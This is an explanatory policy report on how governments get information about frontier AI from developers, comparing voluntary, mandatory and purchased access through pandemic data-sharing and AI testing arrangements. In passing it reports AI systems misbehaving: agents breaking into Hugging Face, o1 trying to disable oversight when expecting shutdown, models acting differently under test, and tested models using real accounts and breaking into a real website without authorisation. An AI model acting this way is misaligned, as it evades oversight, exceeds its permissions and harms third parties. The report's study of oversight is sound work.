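# How governments get information about frontier AI from the companies that hold it

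## What governments need to know about frontier AI and who holds it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, develop these models, and other firms use them in fields such as health care, finance and education. Governments want to oversee them because of concerns ranging from cyberattacks to jobs, but the companies hold most of the information officials would need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that developers know what data went into training, what safety problems came up during development and how a model did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are good, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure.

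Officials therefore face what the experts call an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may choose the wrong measures on thin evidence, but if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. Models improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. Better information would let officials act sooner and with less guesswork, though the dilemma would remain.

### Incidents, usage and capabilities

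An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped its developer's safeguards, though the exact definition varies by law. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After an incident like this, an official has to find out which safeguard failed and whether the same model could soon do the same thing elsewhere. The official needs the developer's logs of what the agent did and the notes of the engineers who investigate, because the victim can see only what happened on its own systems.

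Outsiders have tried to piece incidents together from public material. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, the AI Incident Database, which by then held more than 2,000 reports. It covers tangible harms from systems already in use and leaves out near misses. Other collections rely on the news. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats press coverage as a useful early warning but not as a measure of how much harm occurs, because journalists' interest rises and falls by topic. Press coverage also leaves out near misses that a developer's own staff catch, because journalists have no public trace of them to find.

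Usage information is data on who uses AI systems, for what, how much and with what effect. For example, a labour ministry deciding whether to pay for retraining bookkeepers needs to know whether firms are handing bookkeeping to AI and how fast that is growing. The developer has the raw data in its billing records and its logs of what users asked the model to do. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, publishes some of this in an Economic Index, but most developers have disclosed far less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on openness. The average score for information about their models' effects in the world was 15%, the lowest of any area.

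A survey can provide some of the missing information, but many people do not know which model, if any, is behind the product they use. Developers also have incomplete information about usage. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run a copy, and the firms that host models for download or run them for customers may know more about usage than the developer does. Company logs also do not record effects outside the product, such as whether a bookkeeper lost her job.

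Capability information is evidence of what models can do, including models that the public cannot use. Bank supervisors on both sides of the Atlantic needed it in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that reportedly could find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They had to find out whether it could break the software that banks run on, and how soon someone hostile would have a similar model. Anthropic's testers had the best evidence. Anthropic had given 12 US technology companies and 40 other organisations of its choosing access to the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic chose to hold the model back, and Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have required it to.

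Most public authorities had no access to Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model. The Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about it, but the Fed itself then went without access for at least three months, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) reported that supervisors at the European Central Bank were collecting what information they could about the model so that they could question banks. Of the eight European cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to POLITICO, only Germany's confirmed talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, publicly asked for all relevant institutions to get access, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos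 Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

A government cannot solve this problem by building its own copy. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Access to the model helps a great deal but may not be enough. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that AI companies have but that people who need evidence from them in legal disputes do not, including the model, its training data, the documents that record design decisions, and the software tools that make analysis practical. Even testers who have all of these find only what they think to look for. Bello (2026) notes in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that OpenAI calls its own evaluations "a lower bound".

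### From watching the market to asking the companies

Early proposals for government monitoring of AI asked much less of companies than current ones do. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), whose second author worked at Anthropic, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure the field. Officials would count research papers, follow scores on public benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) and test products on sale, for instance by checking whether face recognition worked equally well on different skin types. A footnote rules out any privileged access to corporate information, so governments would see only what an ordinary customer could.

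That plan dates from a time when researchers published much of the important work and companies sold much of what they built. It would not have helped the Fed with Mythos, which was not on sale to ordinary customers, and it helps even less with models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that a released product produces signals such as user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, while an internal system produces none of them. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that without monitoring, the information gap between governments and industry would widen, new systems would catch policymakers by surprise, and hurried lawmaking would follow. That forecast has held up better than their method.

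By 2024 the discussion had moved to what developers should report. The list proposed by Kolt and colleagues includes usage statistics, incidents and near misses, and evidence of dangerous capabilities. Governments would also receive commercially sensitive details of how companies develop models. Rival developers and independent experts would receive only the material on risks, harms and safeguards, and rivals would have to contribute reports of their own to get it. This scheme is also partly out of date, because it relied on an executive order by President Biden that the US government revoked in 2025. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

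The California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, came out in June 2025. In it, Bommasani and colleagues argued that the companies know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, so a government should draw on what they know and have someone independent check it. They called this "trust but verify", and also proposed a system for reporting harmful events after release, like those for vaccines and aircraft. California's legislature then passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which became law that September, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats producing evidence as the main point of SB 53, which should leave the next round of policymakers better informed than the last.

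Later proposals cover more of what happens inside the companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and stocks of computing hardware. It warns that a catastrophically dangerous model could otherwise appear without officials knowing. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that such a disclosure could cover what the internal models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge of them.

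### Three routes and six tests

A government can get this information through voluntary sharing, mandatory reporting or purchase. Under voluntary sharing, a company has no legal duty to supply information and can stop at any time. Under mandatory reporting, the law requires the company to supply specified information, on a schedule or after an event. In a purchase, the government pays for the information or makes supplying it a term of a contract.

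How a government gets information largely determines who decides what to disclose. A company that shares voluntarily chooses the content, timing and recipients. A legislature that requires disclosure makes those choices itself, but it has to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper see this as circular, since "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". When a government buys AI systems, what it learns depends on bargaining. It needs information about the systems anyway, to be sure of what it is getting, and a large customer can ask for more than a small one, but companies can still refuse to sell.

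The routes are easier to compare using the same six criteria: how much each covers, how long the information takes to arrive, how detailed it is, whether anyone can check it, whether it will keep coming, and whether officials can use it.

Coverage is the share of relevant companies or events that the information includes. If the company with the most dangerous model doesn't report, its absence can matter more than the reports of ten others. Developers may also withhold information because they fear that their competitors will not report, which would leave only the honest ones facing bad publicity. Bommasani and colleagues point to evidence that compliance with reporting rules can be low even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines.

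Delay is the time between an event and when an official can use information about it, including the weeks a report waits to be read. The Fed went three months without Mythos, and during that delay other institutions began patching their software.

How much detail an official needs depends on the decision. An official who is told that a model "passed its biological weapons tests" learns almost nothing without knowing what the tests were. For such a test, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report the size and skills of the testing team, how the team adapted the model for the test, and how much the model adds to what a person could do without AI. But reporting systems with broad criteria have sometimes buried important reports under trivial ones, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of harms.

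Checking is harder for AI than for most products. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China concluded that two companies' models had crossed a "red line" by being able to copy themselves. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had crossed it, as Bello recounts. Both teams had access to the models, so secrecy cannot explain the disagreement. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that forced disclosure works well against trade secrecy but poorly against this problem, which even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not resolve. His ratings of current oversight arrangements are one analyst's judgment, but his distinction between the two problems is useful when a company offers openness as proof of safety.

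Any of these ways of getting information can fail. The British government's AI Security Institute tests new models before release by agreement with their developers. In September 2026, Anthropic for the first time released a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. A duty to report can also end with a change of president, as the one in Biden's order did.

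Last, someone in government must be able to use the information. Kolt and colleagues say the office that receives it needs the security to keep it safe, the technical knowledge to understand it, the legal power and resources to respond, and enough independence to do so impartially. Meeting these needs is expensive. Estimates cited in the California report put the cost of running and reviewing the US cybersecurity agency's compulsory incident reporting system in the billions of dollars over ten years.

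### Why the pandemic is a useful comparison

When the pandemic began in 2020, governments needed data they did not own. They needed location records from phone companies and app makers to judge whether people were staying at home, and daily counts of patients and beds from hospitals to decide where to send staff and supplies. Whittlestone and Clark drew the parallel with AI in 2021, when they remarked that the pandemic had made basic data on citizens' medical status a fundamental input to policy. The comparison is more useful now because governments tried all three routes in the same emergency, asking for data, ordering it and paying for it, and the results are known.

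The comparison with location data is limited because companies already had that data as a by-product of business, and a company that agreed to share it had only to decide in what form. Information about a model's capabilities does not exist until somebody tests the model, which takes skilled staff, computing time and a decision about what to look for. A company that would rather not know can test less, and Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose results may push some developers to do so. The problem is smaller for usage because logs build up automatically, much as location records do. Incidents fall in between because the logs may exist, but someone has to notice that something went wrong and work out why.

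The other limit is that an AI company may have a motive to withhold information. A phone company that handed over movement data was describing its customers, whereas an AI company that reports an incident may be describing its own mistake, and lawsuits or new rules may follow. Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco and oil companies as warnings. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company told the public that such projections were speculative.

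AI companies sometimes volunteer unfavourable findings about their own models. OpenAI, for example, reported that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism in 5% of cases when tests led it to expect a shutdown. Governments could encourage such disclosure as aviation does. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and some aviation reporting schemes give people who come forward limited immunity from punishment. But Bommasani and colleagues also find that reporting systems work best for risks that the regulator and the industry both want to deal with. Airlines and their regulator both want fewer crashes, whereas an AI company may not want its regulator to hear about a bad test result while it is racing rivals to release a model.

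## Voluntary sharing in the pandemic: phone location data

When governments across Europe told people to stay at home in March 2020, mobile phone companies had some of the best evidence of how many complied. The companies log which antenna a phone connects to whenever its owner calls, texts or goes online, so their logs show roughly where customers go. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, wanted to combine this information across the EU. It relied on the companies to share it voluntarily, because the EU's Data Act, which lets public bodies demand company data in an emergency, was still years away.

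### From the request to the first results

Talks with mobile operators began on 23 March, according to a European Commission press release (2020). Eight large companies, including Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom and Orange, agreed to share anonymised data, and the Commission promised to delete it after the crisis, as Total Telecom's *Operators agree to share anonymised data with EU to help track COVID-19* reported. The EU's data protection supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, supported the use of anonymised data. But he warned that such emergency measures usually leave no way to reverse them afterwards, according to McCaskill's *Mobile operators to share location data with EU* (2020).

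The Commission sent its formal request on 8 April. Vespe, Iacus and colleagues, who describe the scheme in *On the use of data from multiple mobile network operators in Europe* (2021), worked at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which received and analysed the data. The Commission and the operators set out their terms in a letter of intent. Researchers could use the data to trace how travel had spread the virus, measure how much restrictions reduced movement, and provide input for models of the epidemic and of the restrictions' economic cost. The parties also aimed to cover every member state.

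The companies kept their customers' individual records and sent origin–destination matrices, tables that count the journeys from each area to every other area in a given period. In an example from Telefónica's *Aggregated and anonymised data from mobile network operators*, one entry is 31,357 journeys between Madrid and Barcelona on Tuesday 17 March. To produce the tables, an operator removed personal details, grouped customers and added small random errors. It also dropped any count below a minimum, because a journey that only two or three people made could identify them.

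The Commission announced the first results on 15 July 2020, 14 weeks after the request. By then 14 operators in 19 EU countries and Norway had supplied data, according to EU Reporter's *Mobility data provides insights into virus spread and containment* (2020). For one of the results, Iacus, Santamaria Serna and colleagues (2020), in *A European regional analysis*, used data from 14 EU countries and Norway to map "mobility functional areas", clusters of places with a lot of travel between them. These clusters often cross regional borders, so a local lockdown that follows a cluster might contain the virus with less disruption to work than one that follows a province. In Austria, the spread of cases in March and April 2020 seemed to follow the clusters more than district borders.

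The scheme later grew to 17 operators in 22 EU countries plus Norway.

### Why the figures did not match

Nobody paid the operators, so the Commission tried to minimize their extra work by asking for matrices they already had. Some operators were already making similar ones for their national governments, while others had to set up a process to produce them.

The tables differed even in what counted as a movement. Several operators recorded one only when a phone had stayed in a new area for a minimum "stop time" of 15 to 60 minutes, depending on the company. A few divided the day into long blocks, such as eight hours, and recorded a movement if the customer had spent most of a block somewhere new.

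Suppose a woman drives from home to a shop in the next town, stays half an hour, spends two hours with her mother in a third town and then drives home. An operator with a 15-minute stop time records three movements. An operator with a 60-minute stop time records two, because the visit to the shop is too short to count. An operator that uses eight-hour blocks may record none, because she spent most of the block at home. One country's figures might therefore be higher than another's because its people travelled more or because its operator counted shorter stops.

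The operators' data also differed in other ways. Some operators reported by municipality and others by postcode or grid square, and the periods ranged from one hour to a full day. Some used their market share to scale their counts up to the whole population.

The Joint Research Centre dealt with this by comparing trends instead of totals. If one operator always counts twice as many movements as another, a fall by half appears as the same percentage change in both sets of figures. This works less well if people change the kind of trips they make. A lockdown that stops quick errands but not commuting would produce a bigger fall in the figures from the operator with the shorter stop time. Vespe and colleagues call the results "mostly comparable". To make them so, they also had to merge the figures into larger areas and longer periods, which lost detail that some operators had supplied.

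Their first recommendation was to agree a common standard before the next emergency, because a standard takes a long time to draft and even longer to put into practice. In comments published with the article, one referee, a Vodafone employee who had supplied data to the project, wrote that European countries interpret privacy law differently, so operators cannot always tell how much anonymisation is enough. The referee added that preparing data to a common standard is expensive, so companies would need a reason to do it. AI companies' usage figures could be similarly hard to compare if each company decides for itself what to count as a user or a task.

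### How the supply ended

Unlike the operators, Apple and Google published mobility reports that anyone could download. Apple launched its reports on 14 April 2020 and suggested that governments could use them as a foundation for new policies (Apple, 2020). The figures showed how requests for directions in Apple Maps had changed in each country or city since 13 January.

Google used location records from people who had switched on the Location History setting, which is off by default. It compared visits to shops, parks, workplaces and other places with the usual level for the same day of the week in January and early February 2020. The figures lagged by two to three days, and Google left gaps where it had too little data to publish figures while protecting privacy. Google's *Mobility Report CSV Documentation* advised against using the figures to compare countries, which was one of the main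 things the Commission wanted to do with the operators' data.

All three sources ended in 2022. Apple's figures end on 13 April, according to *COVID-19 Apple Mobility Trends Reports*, a listing by Rearc, which redistributed them. Evans (2022), in *2 years later, Apple has closed its useful COVID-19 service*, wrote that Apple stopped "quietly and without mention". Google stopped updating its reports on 15 October. Google's *See how your community moved differently due to COVID-19* announced the end without giving a reason and promised to keep the old figures public.

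The operators' scheme closed between those dates, on 30 June, and in this case the parties gave a reason. The next day, GSMA (2021), the operators' trade association, added a note to its page on the scheme, explaining that the Commission and the operators had jointly agreed to stop because they had met their goals and use of the two online tools built on the data had fallen sharply. Mobility data mattered less in that phase of the pandemic.

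A scheme that closes when officials lose interest is unavailable when the next outbreak begins. Mazzoli, Varela-Lasheras and colleagues (2026), in *Nontraditional Data in Pandemic Preparedness and Response*, note that most companies' "Data for Good" programmes, which gave researchers data for public purposes, ended after the pandemic. Researchers who had built their models around those data had to find other sources or pay. The US location-data company SafeGraph, for example, switched from free to paid data. In Spain, by contrast, the transport ministry has published detailed tables of journeys since early 2020, working with Orange Spain and the data firm Nommon.

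### What researchers could not get

Mazzoli and colleagues also surveyed people who had built models of the epidemic about which data they had used and which they had gone without. They sent the survey to a mailing list of modellers at the EU's disease control agency and to the members of a research project, rather than to a random sample. They received 29 replies, mostly from Europe, some from individuals and some from whole teams. Mazzoli and colleagues stress that the results describe only these respondents.

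About 66% of the datasets that respondents had used came with at least one access problem. That figure includes traditional sources such as hospital records and test results, so getting data from public bodies was often hard too. But reluctance to share accounted for 30% of the problems with non-traditional data and 15% of those with traditional data. Respondents could get only 55% of their non-traditional sources from the public domain or through a government agreement, compared with more than 83% of the traditional ones.

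Only 10% of respondents, or about three of the 29, could use all the data they needed.

The 30% does not measure how often companies refuse, because the survey counted as non-traditional any data that health authorities had not originally collected to track disease, or had only recently begun to collect, including sewage tests and surveys of social contacts. The sample also leaned towards people who already believed in such data and had the contacts to get it. Mazzoli and colleagues suspect that modellers outside this group may have had a harder time.

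### Apple, Google and exposure notification

Apple and Google had much more influence over a second kind of information, namely who had been near whom. In ordinary contact tracing, a health worker asks an infected person whom they have met and then warns those people. This was too slow for COVID-19, which people could pass on before they felt ill. On 10 April 2020 the two companies announced a system that would use phones to send the warnings.

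Google's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes how the system worked. Each phone broadcast a random number over Bluetooth and changed it every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones stored the numbers they received. A user who tested positive could agree to upload the keys to their phone's recent numbers. Every other phone downloaded these keys at least once a day, checked them against the numbers it had stored and alerted its owner to any match.

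Because each phone did its own matching, no health authority could see who had met whom. An authority received the keys of infected users who had agreed to share them. When somebody got an alert, the system also shared the day of the contact, its length, the signal strength and how the infected person had been diagnosed, but nothing else. The companies barred apps that used the system from asking for a phone's location. Google's *Exposure Notifications Service Additional Terms* limited access to apps from public health authorities, normally one per country.

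Authorities that wanted a different system had few options, because iPhones did not let ordinary apps exchange Bluetooth signals with other iPhones in the background. The National Health Service (NHS) in England tried anyway, as Meyer (2021) reports in *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing*. It built an app to fill a central database that it could analyse, but the app kept stopping when people were not using it, and after a few months the NHS gave up and adopted the companies' system. In April 2021 the NHS tried to release an update that would have encouraged infected users to upload a list of the restaurants and shops they had visited, but Apple and Google blocked it. Scotland already collected such lists through a separate app, which did not use the companies' system and so did not have to follow their rules.

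The companies also turned down a smaller change, according to *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues, 2023). James Petrie had proposed letting people who received an alert and later tested positive tell the health authority which contact had triggered the alert. Contact tracers could then have linked cases and found the gatherings where many people caught the virus. Apple rejected the idea "out of hand" as a threat to privacy. This account comes from Petrie himself, and several of his co-authors had worked on tracing apps of their own, including one that Apple kept out of its app store. Their explanation is still plausible. They argue that Apple and Google improved their reputations by responding to the pandemic, but that a privacy scandal could have badly damaged those reputations, while making the system work better would have done little for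 them.

As a result, scientists lost information they needed about how long people took to become infectious, which probably changed with each new variant. The phones had recorded when contacts happened, and Masel and colleagues think that even an app with too few users to slow the virus could have answered such questions almost in real time. Singapore ran its own system and used the number of contacts per case to help set its social distancing rules.

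*Public Health, Technology, and Human Rights* (2021) went further, concluding that apps of this kind gave health authorities "almost no information", which also made it hard to tell whether the apps worked. California learned more than that suggests. *Defining Key Performance Indicators for the California COVID-19 Exposure Notification System* counted nearly 11 million activations between December 2020 and July 2021. Of about 1.65 million users who tested positive, 27% shared their codes, and the state identified at least 122,970 users as contacts, typically four days after the infected person's first symptoms or test. Officials could therefore see how much people used the system, but not where they were catching the virus.

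There is a good case for the companies' design. A government that wanted to watch its citizens could use a central database of who met whom, even if it had promised to use it only for health. If the data never leave the phone, nobody has to rely on that promise. Sharon (2020) recounts in *Blind-sided by privacy?* that some of the world's leading privacy experts applauded the design for this reason, although she objects to the power it gave two companies over health policy. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, shared her worry about the companies but also worried about the British government's "propensity to grab surveillance powers".

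Privacy may also have persuaded more people to join. Malekinejad, Mendez-Lizarraga and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming a Pandemic Tool Into a Public Health Asset*, questioned 22 experts who had worked on such systems, and 15 of the 20 who answered the question called mistrust of government a barrier. Most of the experts put privacy first for users' fears and willingness to sign up, but a majority also ranked it below accuracy and below the ability to evaluate the system. Masel and colleagues doubt that privacy affected uptake much. More than 90% of people in Singapore adopted its more intrusive system, compared with about 34% in Germany, which had the highest rate of any country using the companies' design. Singapore is a special case, though, because trust in its government is high and the government had promised to relax some restrictions as more people joined.

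The privacy argument works well against a central database but is weaker against Petrie's proposal, which would have sent extra data only from people who chose to share it. Apple and Google made both decisions, and a health authority that disagreed could either accept them or do without the system.

### The operators' scheme on the six tests

The operators' scheme had good coverage for a voluntary effort. It reached 22 of the EU's 27 members, short of its goal of all 27, and in each country it covered only the customers of participating companies. It probably represented the population better than the Apple and Google reports did, because it included people without smartphones, many of whom were old.

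Once the scheme was running, operators sent new tables every day, and the figures were usually a few days old. Setting it up took much longer. By the time the first public results appeared in July 2020, EU officials were already discussing how to reopen travel. Most operators supplied figures going back to February, so researchers could study the first lockdowns, but only afterwards.

Some operators sent tables more than once a day, with figures for areas as small as a single municipality. The versions that officials could compare across countries were less detailed. For journeys between regions, they gave one weekly figure for working days and another for weekends, and the smallest regions were about the size of a French département.

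The Joint Research Centre could only partly check the data. It tested samples from the operators to check that they were in the agreed form and that nobody could easily identify individuals. It could not recount the journeys because it had no raw records, although the operators explained their methods more fully than the app companies did. The Commission also consulted the operators and GSMA before publishing scientific results. Vespe and colleagues present this consultation as a way to avoid damaging anyone's reputation. It did little harm here, but an AI company with the same right to be consulted could use it to soften a report on its own model.

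Operators supplied the data for about two years, until demand fell. No operator was obliged to stay that long, and the scheme would have been much less useful for comparing countries if a few large operators had left early.

It is harder to say whether officials used the information. The Joint Research Centre built a website where staff of the Commission, the EU's disease control agency and national governments could see the maps and trends, and the Commission recommended the website in its strategy for the winter of 2020. But officials can have access to an analysis without using it in their decisions. Vespe and colleagues write mostly about what governments could do with the results, and the referee from Vodafone asked them to say more about the scheme's actual effect.

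## Voluntary sharing by AI companies: access to models and outside evaluators

Evidence of what a new AI model can do comes from tests, and officials have good reason not to rely on a company to test its own models. Governments have therefore asked for access to the models. Since 2024 the largest American developers have let government testers try some of their models before release, and in autumn 2026 two of them also agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

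### How a testing agreement works

In the United States, AI models are tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

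Under these agreements, a company gives CAISI a model before public release, and CAISI may continue testing it afterward. The company may also supply a version with some or all safeguards removed. Released models normally refuse to help with cyberattacks, and testers who see only refusals cannot tell whether a model is able to help. With the safeguards off, CAISI can test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate a cyberattack, or act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control. The Next Web reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models never released to the public.

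The agreements have no legal force. A company can withdraw from them at any time, and CAISI cannot demand a model or delay a release. A developer that found something alarming in its own tests could lawfully withhold the model from CAISI and release it anyway. The five companies account for most frontier development, but they do not include Meta or any Chinese developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the weights of its models, and as Just Security points out, nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

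CAISI is also small, with fewer than 200 staff to examine models from companies with tens of thousands of researchers. Collin Burns left Anthropic to become CAISI's director, but the White House pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic. Outsiders know little about what the evaluations have achieved, and The Next Web could only presume that the results had informed policy.

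Britain's AI Security Institute depends on the companies' consent too, but it has published detailed results along with the conditions of its tests.

Companies also choose which outsiders can examine their models. Anthropic bypassed the institute with Claude Mythos 5.1, but before the release it gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR had ten working days with the model and could see its written-out reasoning (METR 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR took no payment. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. Because METR was assessing how well the model could do AI research, a government worried about cyberattacks on its hospitals would have needed a different test, run by a tester it could direct.

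### Testing two OpenAI models on a simulated network

On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from testing whether two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months on the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency, had reviewed the design. The network followed many of the practices experts recommend to real companies. In earlier tests the institute had left a weak point for models to find, but it planted none in this one.

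GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra got in on all 11 that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model that the institute used for comparison, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

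The $168 price matters to a security agency because almost any criminal could afford it, if they could get such a model without its safeguards. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol give a rough idea of how fast AI is changing, as does an earlier result. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that his staff had expected the new network "to hold for a lot longer".

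The test also let the institute check OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability on the company's own scale. The institute concluded that its results supported the rating. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

The test's conditions limit what it can show. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company's defenders might well notice an intruder within 15 hours. The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the version on sale. But a government also needs to know what a model could do without safeguards, because safeguards can fail and thieves can steal the model.

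Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI, had reached a more reassuring view of GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that this ability did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened", and the setup error may have helped the model in the British test. Either way, an official who had read only Irregular's assessment would have expected a well-defended network to withstand an attack by the model.

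Even here, the public got the results late. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it within days, and the institute published its results on 1 December. British officials could learn the findings before the launch or soon after, but a power company had only OpenAI's own rating for about two weeks after the launch. Coverage is also limited, because the institute has so far published results on this network only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models.

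Tests without safeguards carry risks. In an evaluation the institute began on 25 July 2026, models from OpenAI and another developer used real accounts and services outside the simulated network without authorisation. According to OpenAI (2026), the institute counted 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular had a similar accident when a configuration mistake connected OpenAI models to the internet. One of them broke into a real website whose name happened to match the fictional target's.

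OpenAI responded by reviewing its terms for outside testing of its models, including when testers may lower safeguards or connect a model to the internet. It had good reason to, but a company that sets the terms of access can also tighten them for worse reasons, and the institute would have no legal way to object.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A test just before release can come too late. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the safety research lab Apollo Research, argues that a company may use a model internally long before selling it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo gives the example of the Hugging Face break-in, saying that its causes arose much earlier in development, so testing a finished model could not have caught them.

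In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment, desks in its offices and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish some safety information because it would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators can see it and publish their conclusions.

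Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive material but cannot veto its findings. Under older terms, Anthropic could block publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those terms, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

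METR published the first results of the deeper access on 5 November, in a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to governments because a company whose models help to build their successors could advance faster than officials can follow. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning, a disagreement that a company's report on itself would be unlikely to contain.

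According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

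In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Companies may be more relaxed about a report that covers four of them than about one that examines a single company's research in depth.

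Some critics think the whole arrangement is misconceived. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to turn down the audit. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that whatever authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants it to.

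The last point is hard to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The worry about independence seems slightly weaker than when Gyges wrote in September, because METR has since said publicly that Anthropic may have crossed its own warning line. But one unwelcome finding is limited evidence of METR's independence, and METR would lose a great deal if Anthropic ended its access.

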